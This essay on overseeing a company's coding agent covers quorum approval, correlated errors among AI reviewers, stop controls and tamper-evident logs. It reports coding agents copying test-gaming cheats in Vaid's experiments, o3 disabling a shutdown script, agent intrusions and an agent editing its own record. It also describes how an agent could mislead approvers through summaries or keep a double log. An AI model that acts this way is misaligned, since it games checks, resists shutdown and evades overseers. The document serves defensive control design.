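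Running a model several times gives some variety, but not much. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly reviewers' errors correlate, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the reviewers err on exactly the same cases. Repeated answers from one model scored 0.68, different models from one family 0.52, and models from different families 0.47.

The model that wrote a change should not approve it. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues found that code authors acted on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the model, compared with 53 percent on changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in the model's code. They concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on the model's code, but acknowledged that nobody can measure this cleanly. The difference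 is modest and could arise because models and people write different kinds of bugs, but it could also arise because the writer and reviewer share a blind spot.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers measure how often models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

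Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different developers. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with CAPA, a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy. Accuracy matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions by chance. CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no more agreement than chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more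 alike, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others of similar ability from different developers.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. An approver that resembles the company's agent would let through the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

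Both 2025 papers relied mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models that developers have since surpassed. Later work has looked at models acting as judges, which is closer to what an approver does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey statistics to express a panel's worth as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

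Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models, from seven families, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, since an answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

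*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to newer models picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing developers, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8 percent, when one model is wrong, each of the others is wrong on the same case about 60 percent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar loss for online shopping labels.

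| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and instructions | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

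Effective votes measure how much independent information a panel provides, not how accurate it is. The three leading models were more accurate than the ten small judges, 93 percent to 60 percent, despite having fewer effective votes. A company should therefore not replace good reviewers with bad ones for variety, but it also should not treat agreement among the three good ones as three separate confirmations.

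### Whether people's errors are more independent

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than people's. They worry about a developer that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. If the results share a hidden error and the developer counts them as separate evidence, it could be far too confident in its overall verdict, even if each result looks sound. An approval quorum combines signatures as evidence in the same way.

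Forecasting research provides some evidence that AI models' errors are more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli likewise estimates that a panel of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on tasks where the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5.

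People are probably still more independent than today's leading models, but by less than these two comparisons suggest. The human forecasting range comes from earlier research on other questions. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random from a large pool, whereas the company's five engineers share an employer and its documentation. Even Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same programming mistakes.

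### When one agent's choice changes another's

Models that would otherwise fail independently can fail together if they see one another's decisions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents to test how cheating spreads among them. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions before running them.

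Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate cheat and have the submission accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

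Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered cheating from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating also spread between neighbors in networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

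These results do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw.

More importantly for the company, Vaid measured agents doing work, not approvers deciding whether to sign. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying: the "accepted" label acts as permission, and the teammate's code shows how to pass the test. An approver could respond to the permission, but it doesn't need to be shown how to sign. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was the same model as the agents that copied them, so how a model behaves in one role is a poor guide to how it behaves in another. None of these experiments tested whether one reviewer's verdict changes another's.

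The company should guard against it anyway, because the possible harm is large and prevention is easy. Suppose each of three approvers wrongly accepts 5 percent of harmful changes. If they decide separately and their errors are independent, all three accept one harmful change in 8,000. If the second and third see the earlier signatures and each go along with a mistaken approval half the time, all three accept one in 80, even if the three are different models.

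The approval tool can hide signatures and comments until every approver has decided, and it can start each review in a new session. Vaid's data support using new sessions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39 percent of fresh agents that took over with the first agent's notes. Without any earlier accepted cheat, 32 percent cheated.

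### Mixing models, fixed rules and people

Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best forecasting groups combined accurate models whose errors differed, and that Grok 4 contributed more than its share for this reason. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the structure of 38 models' writing and selected groups of five that differed most. When these groups decided by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

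A model's supplier is a poor guide to such differences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. Combining strong and weak models can raise or lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' panel of 11 was less accurate than the three leading models on general questions (91.5 against 93.3 percent) but more accurate on a set of safety questions (71.3 against 68.0 percent).

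The voting rule also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. If any reviewer can veto a change, a correct minority can block a bad change that the majority would approve. But fifteen reviewers with vetoes would also block many good changes, so the company might give a veto to only one or two.

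Fixed rules fail for different reasons from models, because a rule doesn't learn from the text that models are trained on. A rule fails when its author overlooked something or when it receives false facts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines the two. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox's fixed limits. A separate reviewing agent examined the other 720 and refused seven. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of reviewer to provide firm guarantees. The company can therefore use fixed rules wherever it can state the answer in advance, and use models only for changes that need interpretation. For example, a fixed rule can refuse any edit to the approver list that arrives through the ordinary queue.

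A human approver may add little protection to a model's review if both answer the same narrow question. In Anthropic's experiment, the model missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers did worse on the commands the model missed than on those it caught, so their errors weren't independent of the model's.

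People are more useful for deciding whether anyone should make the change at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a group of models, however large, judges work against a specification it did not write and cannot question. If an engineer asks for code that turns off night-time alarms, every model may correctly confirm that the code does so. Claude Code users also seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests to run individual commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

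For acts that change controls, the company should therefore keep all five keys with people and also require a model's review. The model could block a change or require an answer to its objection, but its approval would not replace anyone's signature. If the company does give keys to models, they should hold at most two of the five, so that every quorum includes a person. Even then, if both models made the same error, one mistaken engineer could complete a quorum.

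The company can test for shared errors before it relies on two models. It could collect 200 harmful changes with known faults and record which ones each model approves. If each model misses ten and their errors are independent, both would miss the same change in about 0.5 cases on average. An overlap of six would show that the second model adds little. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. A supplier's update to a model in effect replaces one approver with another, so the company would have to repeat the test after each update. The update should also need the same four signatures as any other change to the approver list.

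## Keeping the power to stop and a record that cannot be rewritten

Even if people hold all five keys and a model checks their work, three approvers will eventually sign a change they should have refused. The harm then depends mostly on how long the change takes to come into force and how quickly somebody can cancel it or halt the agent. Afterwards, investigators need a record that the agent could not edit.

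### The Drift theft

Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the theft from public records. A Security Council of five people controlled the platform's settings, and any two of them could change anything immediately.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, according to the security company Blockaid, because it has to refer to a recent block. A durable nonce replaces that reference with a number stored in a separate account, and the transaction stays valid until somebody changes the number. (These nonces are unrelated to the secret nonces in a Schnorr signature.) This helps people who sign on an offline machine and submit the transaction later. But a signer who changes their mind can't withdraw the signature unless whoever controls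 the account changes the number.

By 23 March, the attackers had signatures from two council members, probably after showing them misleading requests. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member for ordinary reasons, and the change happened to invalidate those signatures. By 30 March, the attackers had two valid signatures again. BlockSec suggests the handover may have helped the attackers, since signers expect unfamiliar administrative requests at such times.

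On 1 April, about a minute after Drift tested a legitimate withdrawal, the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became the platform's administrator. They listed a worthless token of their own as collateral, inflated its price through a data source they controlled, and loosened the withdrawal limits. Then they borrowed real assets against the token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

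BlockSec's explanation of how the signers were fooled is partly inference, because BlockSec wrote it two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full account. The timings come from the blockchain. Drift also described a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers through durable nonces in its first statement, which Garcia (2026) quotes.

### Approvals with a first and a last day

Drift lacked two ordinary precautions. If the approvals had expired, the attackers could not have stored them until a convenient moment. A two-day delay before the transfer of control took effect would have given other council members time to see it and object.

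The lending platform Compound has used both precautions for years. Its timelock is a program that holds each approved change for at least two days. The change lapses if nobody carries it out within the next 14 days. Shortening the delay is also a change that has to wait, because otherwise an attacker would shorten it first. Drift's attackers took over the administrator's role before doing anything else, so a delay that the administrator could switch off would not have helped Drift.

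At the company with the coding agent, if three people approve a change to the monitor on Monday, it might take effect on Wednesday and lapse a week later. The program that verifies signatures should enforce both dates, using a clock that the agent can't set. Any change to the approver list should also cancel every pending approval. This happened by luck at Drift and delayed the attackers by a few days.

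A delay before changes take effect helps only if someone reviews the pending changes. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a malicious proposal to Beanstalk, a platform whose users voted on changes. The proposal was public for about a day before the attacker borrowed enough tokens to win the vote alone. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

In September 2021, an update containing an error passed Compound's public review and waiting period, and the platform began paying out far too many tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had a control to switch off the payments and that a repair would take about seven days to go through the same process. The waiting period had not prevented the error, and it now delayed the repair. A company can avoid such slow repairs by applying the delay only to new code, so that a return to the last approved version takes effect at once.

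A two-day wait before a change takes effect would often run out before anyone happened to notice something odd. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the three sets of AI incidents disclosed in July and August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute noticed its agent's conduct within four days, Hugging Face took days to find the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic found its earliest incident, from April, only in a July review. A pending change is easier to catch than an intrusion, though, because the company knows it exists. The approval tool can send the exact change to people who did not sign it, by a route the agent doesn't control.

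### Why one person should be able to stop

The company already lets any one member of its security staff suspend the agent, and someone who notices a bad change during the waiting period should be able to cancel it just as easily. Suppose five people have this power, each has an even chance of noticing trouble and acting in time, and an attacker controls each with probability 0.05, as before.

| People needed to stop | Chance that enough act in time | Chance that an attacker controls enough to force a stop |
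|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Letting one person stop the agent makes sabotage ten times as likely as requiring two, but it also cuts the chance of missing a real emergency from 19 to 3 percent. If one day in a hundred brings a real emergency, and a saboteur who can force a stop always does so, the one-person rule is better whenever an emergency would do more than about 130 times as much harm as a needless stop. A wiped log or a disabled monitor could easily be that much worse than losing half a day of the agent's work. For an agent that runs a hospital's medicine orders, a needless stop might be nearly as bad as the emergency, so the company would have to require two people.

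Honest false alarms also interrupt the agent's work. If ten security employees each halt the agent needlessly once a year, and restoring it takes half a day each time, the company loses five days of the agent's work annually. If managers complain about those days, the next person will hesitate to halt the agent, which is a greater loss than the five days.

The power to cancel changes could also be used for sabotage. An attacker with one employee's credentials could cancel every repair to a hole in the monitor, and a person who can cancel any change can cancel their own removal. The company could let four of the five approvers override a cancellation, and bar anyone from cancelling a change to their own powers. Compound limited its stop power differently, with a "pause guardian" that could switch off borrowing and some other functions but could not switch them back on or prevent customers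 from withdrawing their money.

The power to stop should also be limited to the agent, because halting the monitor or the log would leave the agent running unwatched. It is safer for the policy engine to refuse all the agent's requests if it has received no signed message from the monitor in the past minute, so that an attack on the monitor mainly stops the agent.

Under European safety law for machinery, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Likewise, lifting an AI agent's suspension should not set off its queued tasks, because some of them may be the reason it was suspended.

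### Microsoft's position on shutdown

Microsoft addressed shutdown twice in autumn 2026, first as a rule for models and then as a rule for the companies that run them. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September for its own models. Under the draft, the models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people, and any other AI system they delegate work to must also honor shutdown instructions. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027.

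On 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume any advanced model could be compromised and should contain it from the start (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He said an authorized person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down, even "mid-task". He also wants tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, in a form people can read, and audits that do not depend on the model under review.

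The October position is the sounder basis for a stop control, because a control that needs the model's cooperation may fail exactly when the company needs it. In a 2025 experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems, warned it that a script would shut down its machine partway through, and told it to allow the shutdown. In seven of 100 runs, o3 disabled the script anyway, which it could do because it had permission to edit the script file. Training might reduce the seven to zero in that test, but moving the script to another machine would have removed the opportunity to disable it.

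The September rule still matters, especially the part about delegated work. An agent may have started other agents on servers that the security staff don't know about, and a stop control can't reach a program that nobody has listed. Nadella's phrase "an authorized person" also implies that one person is enough. That makes the list of authorized people a control too, and changing it should require the same signatures and delay as changing the list of approvers.

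### Revocation that works in practice

On 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, struggled to stop faulty software because they had no plan for doing so. They had updated seven of eight trading servers, and the eighth began sending unwanted orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, the engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then started sending unwanted orders too. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as alarms.

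Splitting a key into shares makes this kind of emergency harder to handle. Binance needed about four hours to cancel an authorization its attackers had obtained, partly because no complete key existed for signing a cancellation. In general, if signing anything takes three of the five people who hold shares, signing a revocation also takes three.

One way around this is to create separate keys used only for stop orders and have the verifying program accept a stop order signed with any one of them. Another method comes from encrypted email, where users commonly sign a revocation certificate when they create their key and store the certificate offline. A group with a shared key could do the same at its first meeting by jointly signing a statement that nobody should accept the key any longer and giving copies to several custodians. Someone who steals a copy can only use it to take the key out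 of service.

Either message still has to reach the program that checks signatures. Web browsers have often accepted a certificate when they could not contact the server that lists revoked ones, so an attacker who controls the network can keep a revoked certificate in use by blocking that server. The company can reverse this default by having its program reject any key that lacks a statement, no more than an hour old, that the key is still good. Short-lived credentials have a similar effect. If the agent's access tokens last an hour, a suspended agent loses all its access within an hour, even if the staff forgot to revoke some tokens. However, if the service that issues tokens fails, legitimate work stops too.

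A company has to try a stop to find out how long it takes. A quarterly drill should start when somebody orders a halt at an awkward hour, with one key holder deliberately unavailable, and end when every token and scheduled job has stopped working. The company can also use the result to decide how tightly to limit the agent's activity. If the drill takes 40 minutes and the agent may read 20 customer records a minute, a runaway agent could read 800 before the halt is complete.

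### DigiNotar's unreliable logs

Once a system has been stopped, its overseers need to find out what happened. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates in July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google's websites and did not tell the public. In August, somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The public learned of the fraud only after an Iranian user asked about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's genuine keys.

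The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), explains that DigiNotar kept most of its logs on servers the intruder had taken over, and that somebody had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT could use suspicious entries as leads, but it could not treat their absence as evidence that nothing had happened. It also found serial numbers on the servers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's records.

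Nobody could produce a complete list of the false certificates, so browser makers could not reject only those. They stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt by 20 September. If the company's agent could write to its own log, it would face the same doubt, and even a well-behaved agent could not prove that it had done nothing wrong.

### Hash chains

Cryptography can make a change to the data on a disk detectable to anyone who holds a small piece of information from before the change, but it can't stop someone with full control of the disk from making the change. The simplest method is a hash chain. The logging program hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, the third together with the second hash, and so on. If someone alters entry 500, hash 500 and every hash after it will change.

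An intruder who controls the log can recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the latest hash must also be kept somewhere the intruder can't change it. Haber and Stornetta described linked records in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), and in 1995 their company, Surety, began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. If someone later rewrote Surety's records, the recomputed hash would not match the one printed in libraries' copies of the newspaper.

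A hash chain is slow to check because an auditor may have to work through every later entry to confirm that one entry belongs to it. Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that such a check could require 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their alternative, based on a Merkle tree, required three kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

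A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called the tree head.

Suppose an auditor has the tree head and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8.

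1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for 3–4.
2. Combining that with the hash for 1–2 gives the hash for 1–4.
3. Combining that with the hash for 5–8 gives a root, which the auditor compares with the one in the tree head.

If they match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor has it, because finding a different entry that leads to the same root is believed to be infeasible. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the proof for a billion has about 30.

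The auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log since the last visit. Suppose it had six entries then and has eight now. The operator sends a consistency proof made of three hashes, covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both roots match the tree heads, the first six entries are unchanged. The auditor can check this without reading any of the entries.

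### Witnesses against a double history

A dishonest operator, or an agent that has taken over the operator's server, can still keep two logs and show security staff one in which the agent behaved well while showing approvers another. Each log has a valid tree head and correct proofs, so nobody discovers the fraud until someone from each group compares what they received.

Witnesses make that comparison automatically. A witness is a small program, run by someone independent, that stores the last tree head it accepted. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old head to the new, and signs the new head only if the proof is correct. Readers then reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

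This is another use of quorum signing, with slightly different arithmetic. If readers require *w* signatures from *m* witnesses, an operator can get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least 2*w* − *m* witnesses sign both. If readers require three of five signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. Requiring four of five raises that to three corrupt witnesses, but two broken witnesses would prevent the operator from publishing new heads. The company could run two witnesses itself and ask its auditor, a customer and a business partner to run the other three. The outside witnesses would see only hashes, so they could learn nothing about the company's affairs except how fast the log grows.

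Those witnesses need to receive tree heads often, because an agent that gains control of the log can erase whatever it did since the last head without being detected. Publishing a head every minute instead of every day cuts that window from as much as a day to at most a minute.

### Certificate Transparency and Go's checksum database

Google engineers built the largest such system in response to cases like DigiNotar's. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies how it works. A certificate issuer submits each new certificate to public logs run by different organizations. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, usually within 24 hours. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without these promises. Website owners can search the logs for certificates in their name that they never ordered.

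In September 2015, Google's staff did this and found a certificate for google.com issued by Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec. Symantec said employees had made it during a test, and initially reported 23 test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec eventually reported 164 for real websites and another 2,458 for domain names nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had to rely on Symantec's count.

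The system can also expose small faults. In 2021, an independent monitor found that one log's entries no longer matched its signed tree head. A single bit had flipped in one of tens of millions of entries, probably because of a hardware fault. The operator could not repair the log without contradicting what it had already signed, so the log stopped accepting certificates.

In practice, the protection is weaker than the mathematics allows. Browsers mostly rely on signed promises from two or more logs and seldom fetch an inclusion proof, partly because asking a log about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting.

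The Go programming language applies the same idea to software. Since 2019, its tools have checked each package a programmer downloads against a hash in the checksum database, a public log that Google runs. The programmer's computer stores the last tree head it saw and requires proof that the new one extends it. A package's author therefore can't quietly replace a version after release or send one victim a different file.

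That guarantee doesn't make the file safe. In 2021, somebody published a malicious copy of a popular Go database package under nearly the same name, and later changed the public source code to a clean version. Anyone who then reviewed the source saw nothing wrong, but Google's download service kept supplying the malicious version. The security company Socket discovered it in 2025. The log had worked as designed, because everyone received the same malicious file.

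### Entries that nobody made

A Merkle tree can prove what was recorded, but not that the record is complete or that the entries were true when they were written. If the coding agent finds a route to the database that bypasses the policy engine, its reads will not be logged. If the agent writes its own entries, the log will preserve any misleading account it gives of its actions.

Certificate Transparency partly solves this by making an action take effect only if it is recorded. An issuer can create a certificate in secret, but Chrome won't accept it. The company can apply the same rule to its monitor by having the server run a new version only if it comes with an inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures. An unrecorded change would then have no effect by that route. For actions without such a check, the company has to compare independent records. If the database counted 5,000 reads by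 the agent and the policy engine logged 4,200, somebody should investigate the difference.

Lowenstein Sandler recommends a test prompted by the agent that edited its own public record during the AISI evaluation. A company picks one important task that an agent has performed and tries to reconstruct it from records alone, including the instructions the agent received, the credentials it used and the actions that needed approval. The company then asks which of those records someone could have edited and which will still exist in 90 days. The firm also advises companies to consider whether agents need write access to anything that may later serve as evidence.

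Permanent records can conflict with privacy law, which may require a company to delete a customer's details. One solution is to store each entry elsewhere and put only a hash of it, computed with a random number, in the tree. Deleting the entry and the random number leaves a meaningless hash, and the rest of the tree can still be checked. But this also lets someone delete evidence, so the company required three signatures for each deletion.

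Even a complete and accurate log helps only if someone acts on it. In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian certificate issuer had created twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses. The certificates dated back to February 2024 and had been in the public logs, but Cloudflare's alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.

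### Two days at Bybit, four minutes at Binance

Detection is more useful the earlier in an attack it comes. Attackers changed Safe's signing page two days before the Bybit theft. The altered script did not affect other customers' transfers, but Safe's server sent the same file to every visitor, so an outside program could have fetched it every ten minutes and compared its hash with a log of approved versions. That check could have raised the alarm nearly two days before the theft.

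A crude version of that outside record existed. A public web archive had saved copies of the script from before and after the change, and investigators used them to work out when the script was changed. The attackers removed their code from Safe's page after the theft, but they could not alter the archived copies. The archive helped explain the theft but did not prevent it, because nobody had been comparing the copies.

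Binance had far less time, because the first XRP transfers took only four minutes. According to Binance, its wallets had also sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, two other currencies, before an internal alert prompted an investigation. A log could not have recovered those coins, and few people could have reached a stop button that quickly.

However, the attackers had needed one slower step, which was to deploy their own program near the signing service. They did this at least nine minutes before the first transfer, and perhaps almost three hours before. If new programs there had required a one-day wait and a notice to the security staff, the staff would have had a day's warning. The company can't delay every deployment by a day, because its agent deploys programs all the time, but it can delay deployments to the few servers that hold the monitor, the log and the approval service.

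## Judging whether the protection holds

The company now has a quorum, a waiting period, a stop control and a log that its agent can't rewrite unnoticed. A large customer wants to know whether these protections work, so the company hires an outside assessor. The company wants to claim that no change to the monitor, the rules or the log takes effect unless three people have independently approved it. Three valid signatures support only part of that claim, because whether the approvals were independent also depends on the accounts and screens the approvers used and on the approvers themselves.

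### Inspecting the three-of-five quorum

NIST's guide for assessors describes three ways to gather evidence: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing whether a mechanism works. On paper, the company has five approvers, five signing keys and a threshold of three. The assessor checks each assumption behind that arrangement, basing each check on a published control or a known failure.

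| Assumption | Check | Basis for the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people each control one key | Match every key and delegated permission to a person | Ronin, where an old permission supplied the fifth signature | Five people, no delegations |
| No single account can use three keys | List who can reset each approver's login, and try a reset on a test account | KelpDAO, where one developer's session keys reached both nodes | One identity provider unlocks three of the keys |
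| Approvers see what they sign | Watch an approval and compare the screen with the signed data | Bybit, where the two differed | All five read the same summary, which the agent wrote |
| Approvers can judge a change | Ask each to explain a recent one | NIST's control CM-5(4) | All five can, in the summary's words |
| The approved version is running | Compare the running monitor's hash with the signed one | SolarWinds, where the build differed from the source | The hashes match |
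| Old approvals lapse | Submit an expired approval | Drift, where attackers stored signatures | The verifying program refuses it |
| The agent cannot edit the log | Try to edit it from the agent's account | DigiNotar, where the intruder could reach the logs | The log server refuses |

The second result undermines the claim. Whoever controls the identity provider can sign as three approvers, so one takeover is enough to approve a harmful change. If the other two approvers share a second provider, moving one of the three to it would give that provider control of three approvers instead. That person therefore needs a key that works without either login.

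The shared summary is a weakness even if every account is secure. The signature theorem's guarantee depends on how many approvers are corrupted, and here none are. The agent still has to deceive three people, but it can do so with one false sentence in the summary. At least three approvers therefore need to read the change itself.

To test whether approvers notice false summaries, the assessor can set the verifying program to reject certain harmless changes, then submit those changes with the wrong descriptions. An approver who misses 14 percent of these mismatches would have about a 5 percent chance of catching 20 in a row. To get the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, the assessor would need about 60 tests without a miss, which is as many control-changing requests as the company normally handles in 12 weeks.

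The evidence also has to come through a channel the agent doesn't control. At KelpDAO, the altered nodes returned accurate data to the monitoring tools. An account list that the agent exported is therefore weaker evidence than one the assessor gets directly from the identity provider, preferably on a day that isn't in the agent's calendar.

Before any repairs, the company may claim that a change made by the route the assessor tested takes effect only with three valid signatures from listed keys. It may also claim that the monitor now running is the version the approvers signed, that old approvals expire, and that someone who steals two keys but has no other access cannot approve a change.

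It must not claim that three people judged each change independently, or that an attacker must compromise three approvers separately. It also shouldn't give a probability of failure, since nobody has measured one. After the repairs, it can make a stronger claim, but it should give the inspection date and list what the approvers still share, such as their employer and the supplier of their keys.

### What a proof can establish

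The assessor tested the verifying program with one expired approval. Formal verification could settle such questions for every possible input. In this method, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property.

Amazon Web Services used it for Cedar, an open-source language for writing policy rules. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* that each rule either permits or forbids something, and the engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The developers wrote a short model of the engine in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They proved, among other properties, that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules and that the engine refuses any request that no rule permits.

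Suppose the company writes a rule that forbids its agent to change anything labelled as a monitor setting. Forbid rules always take precedence over permissions, so no permission that someone adds later can override it, however broad. But an administrator can still delete the rule. It also won't apply if a new settings file lacks the label, or if the agent's request arrives under an engineer's account, because the engine is then evaluating the rule correctly but with wrong information.

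The proofs are about the Lean model, but the program that runs in practice is written in Rust and is more than nine times as long. The developers run both on millions of random inputs and check that the answers match. They also test the parts of the program that have no model. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and the tests exposed 21 more. Six of the 21 appeared in tests of how the program prints rules and reads them back, which the proofs didn't cover.

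Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation, so if an engineer misspells a field name in a forbid rule, Cedar may allow what the rule should have blocked. A separate validator catches such mistakes beforehand, and Disselkoen and colleagues proved that the rules it accepts never cause this kind of error when requests have the expected format. An assessor should therefore ask whether the company runs the validator on every edit.

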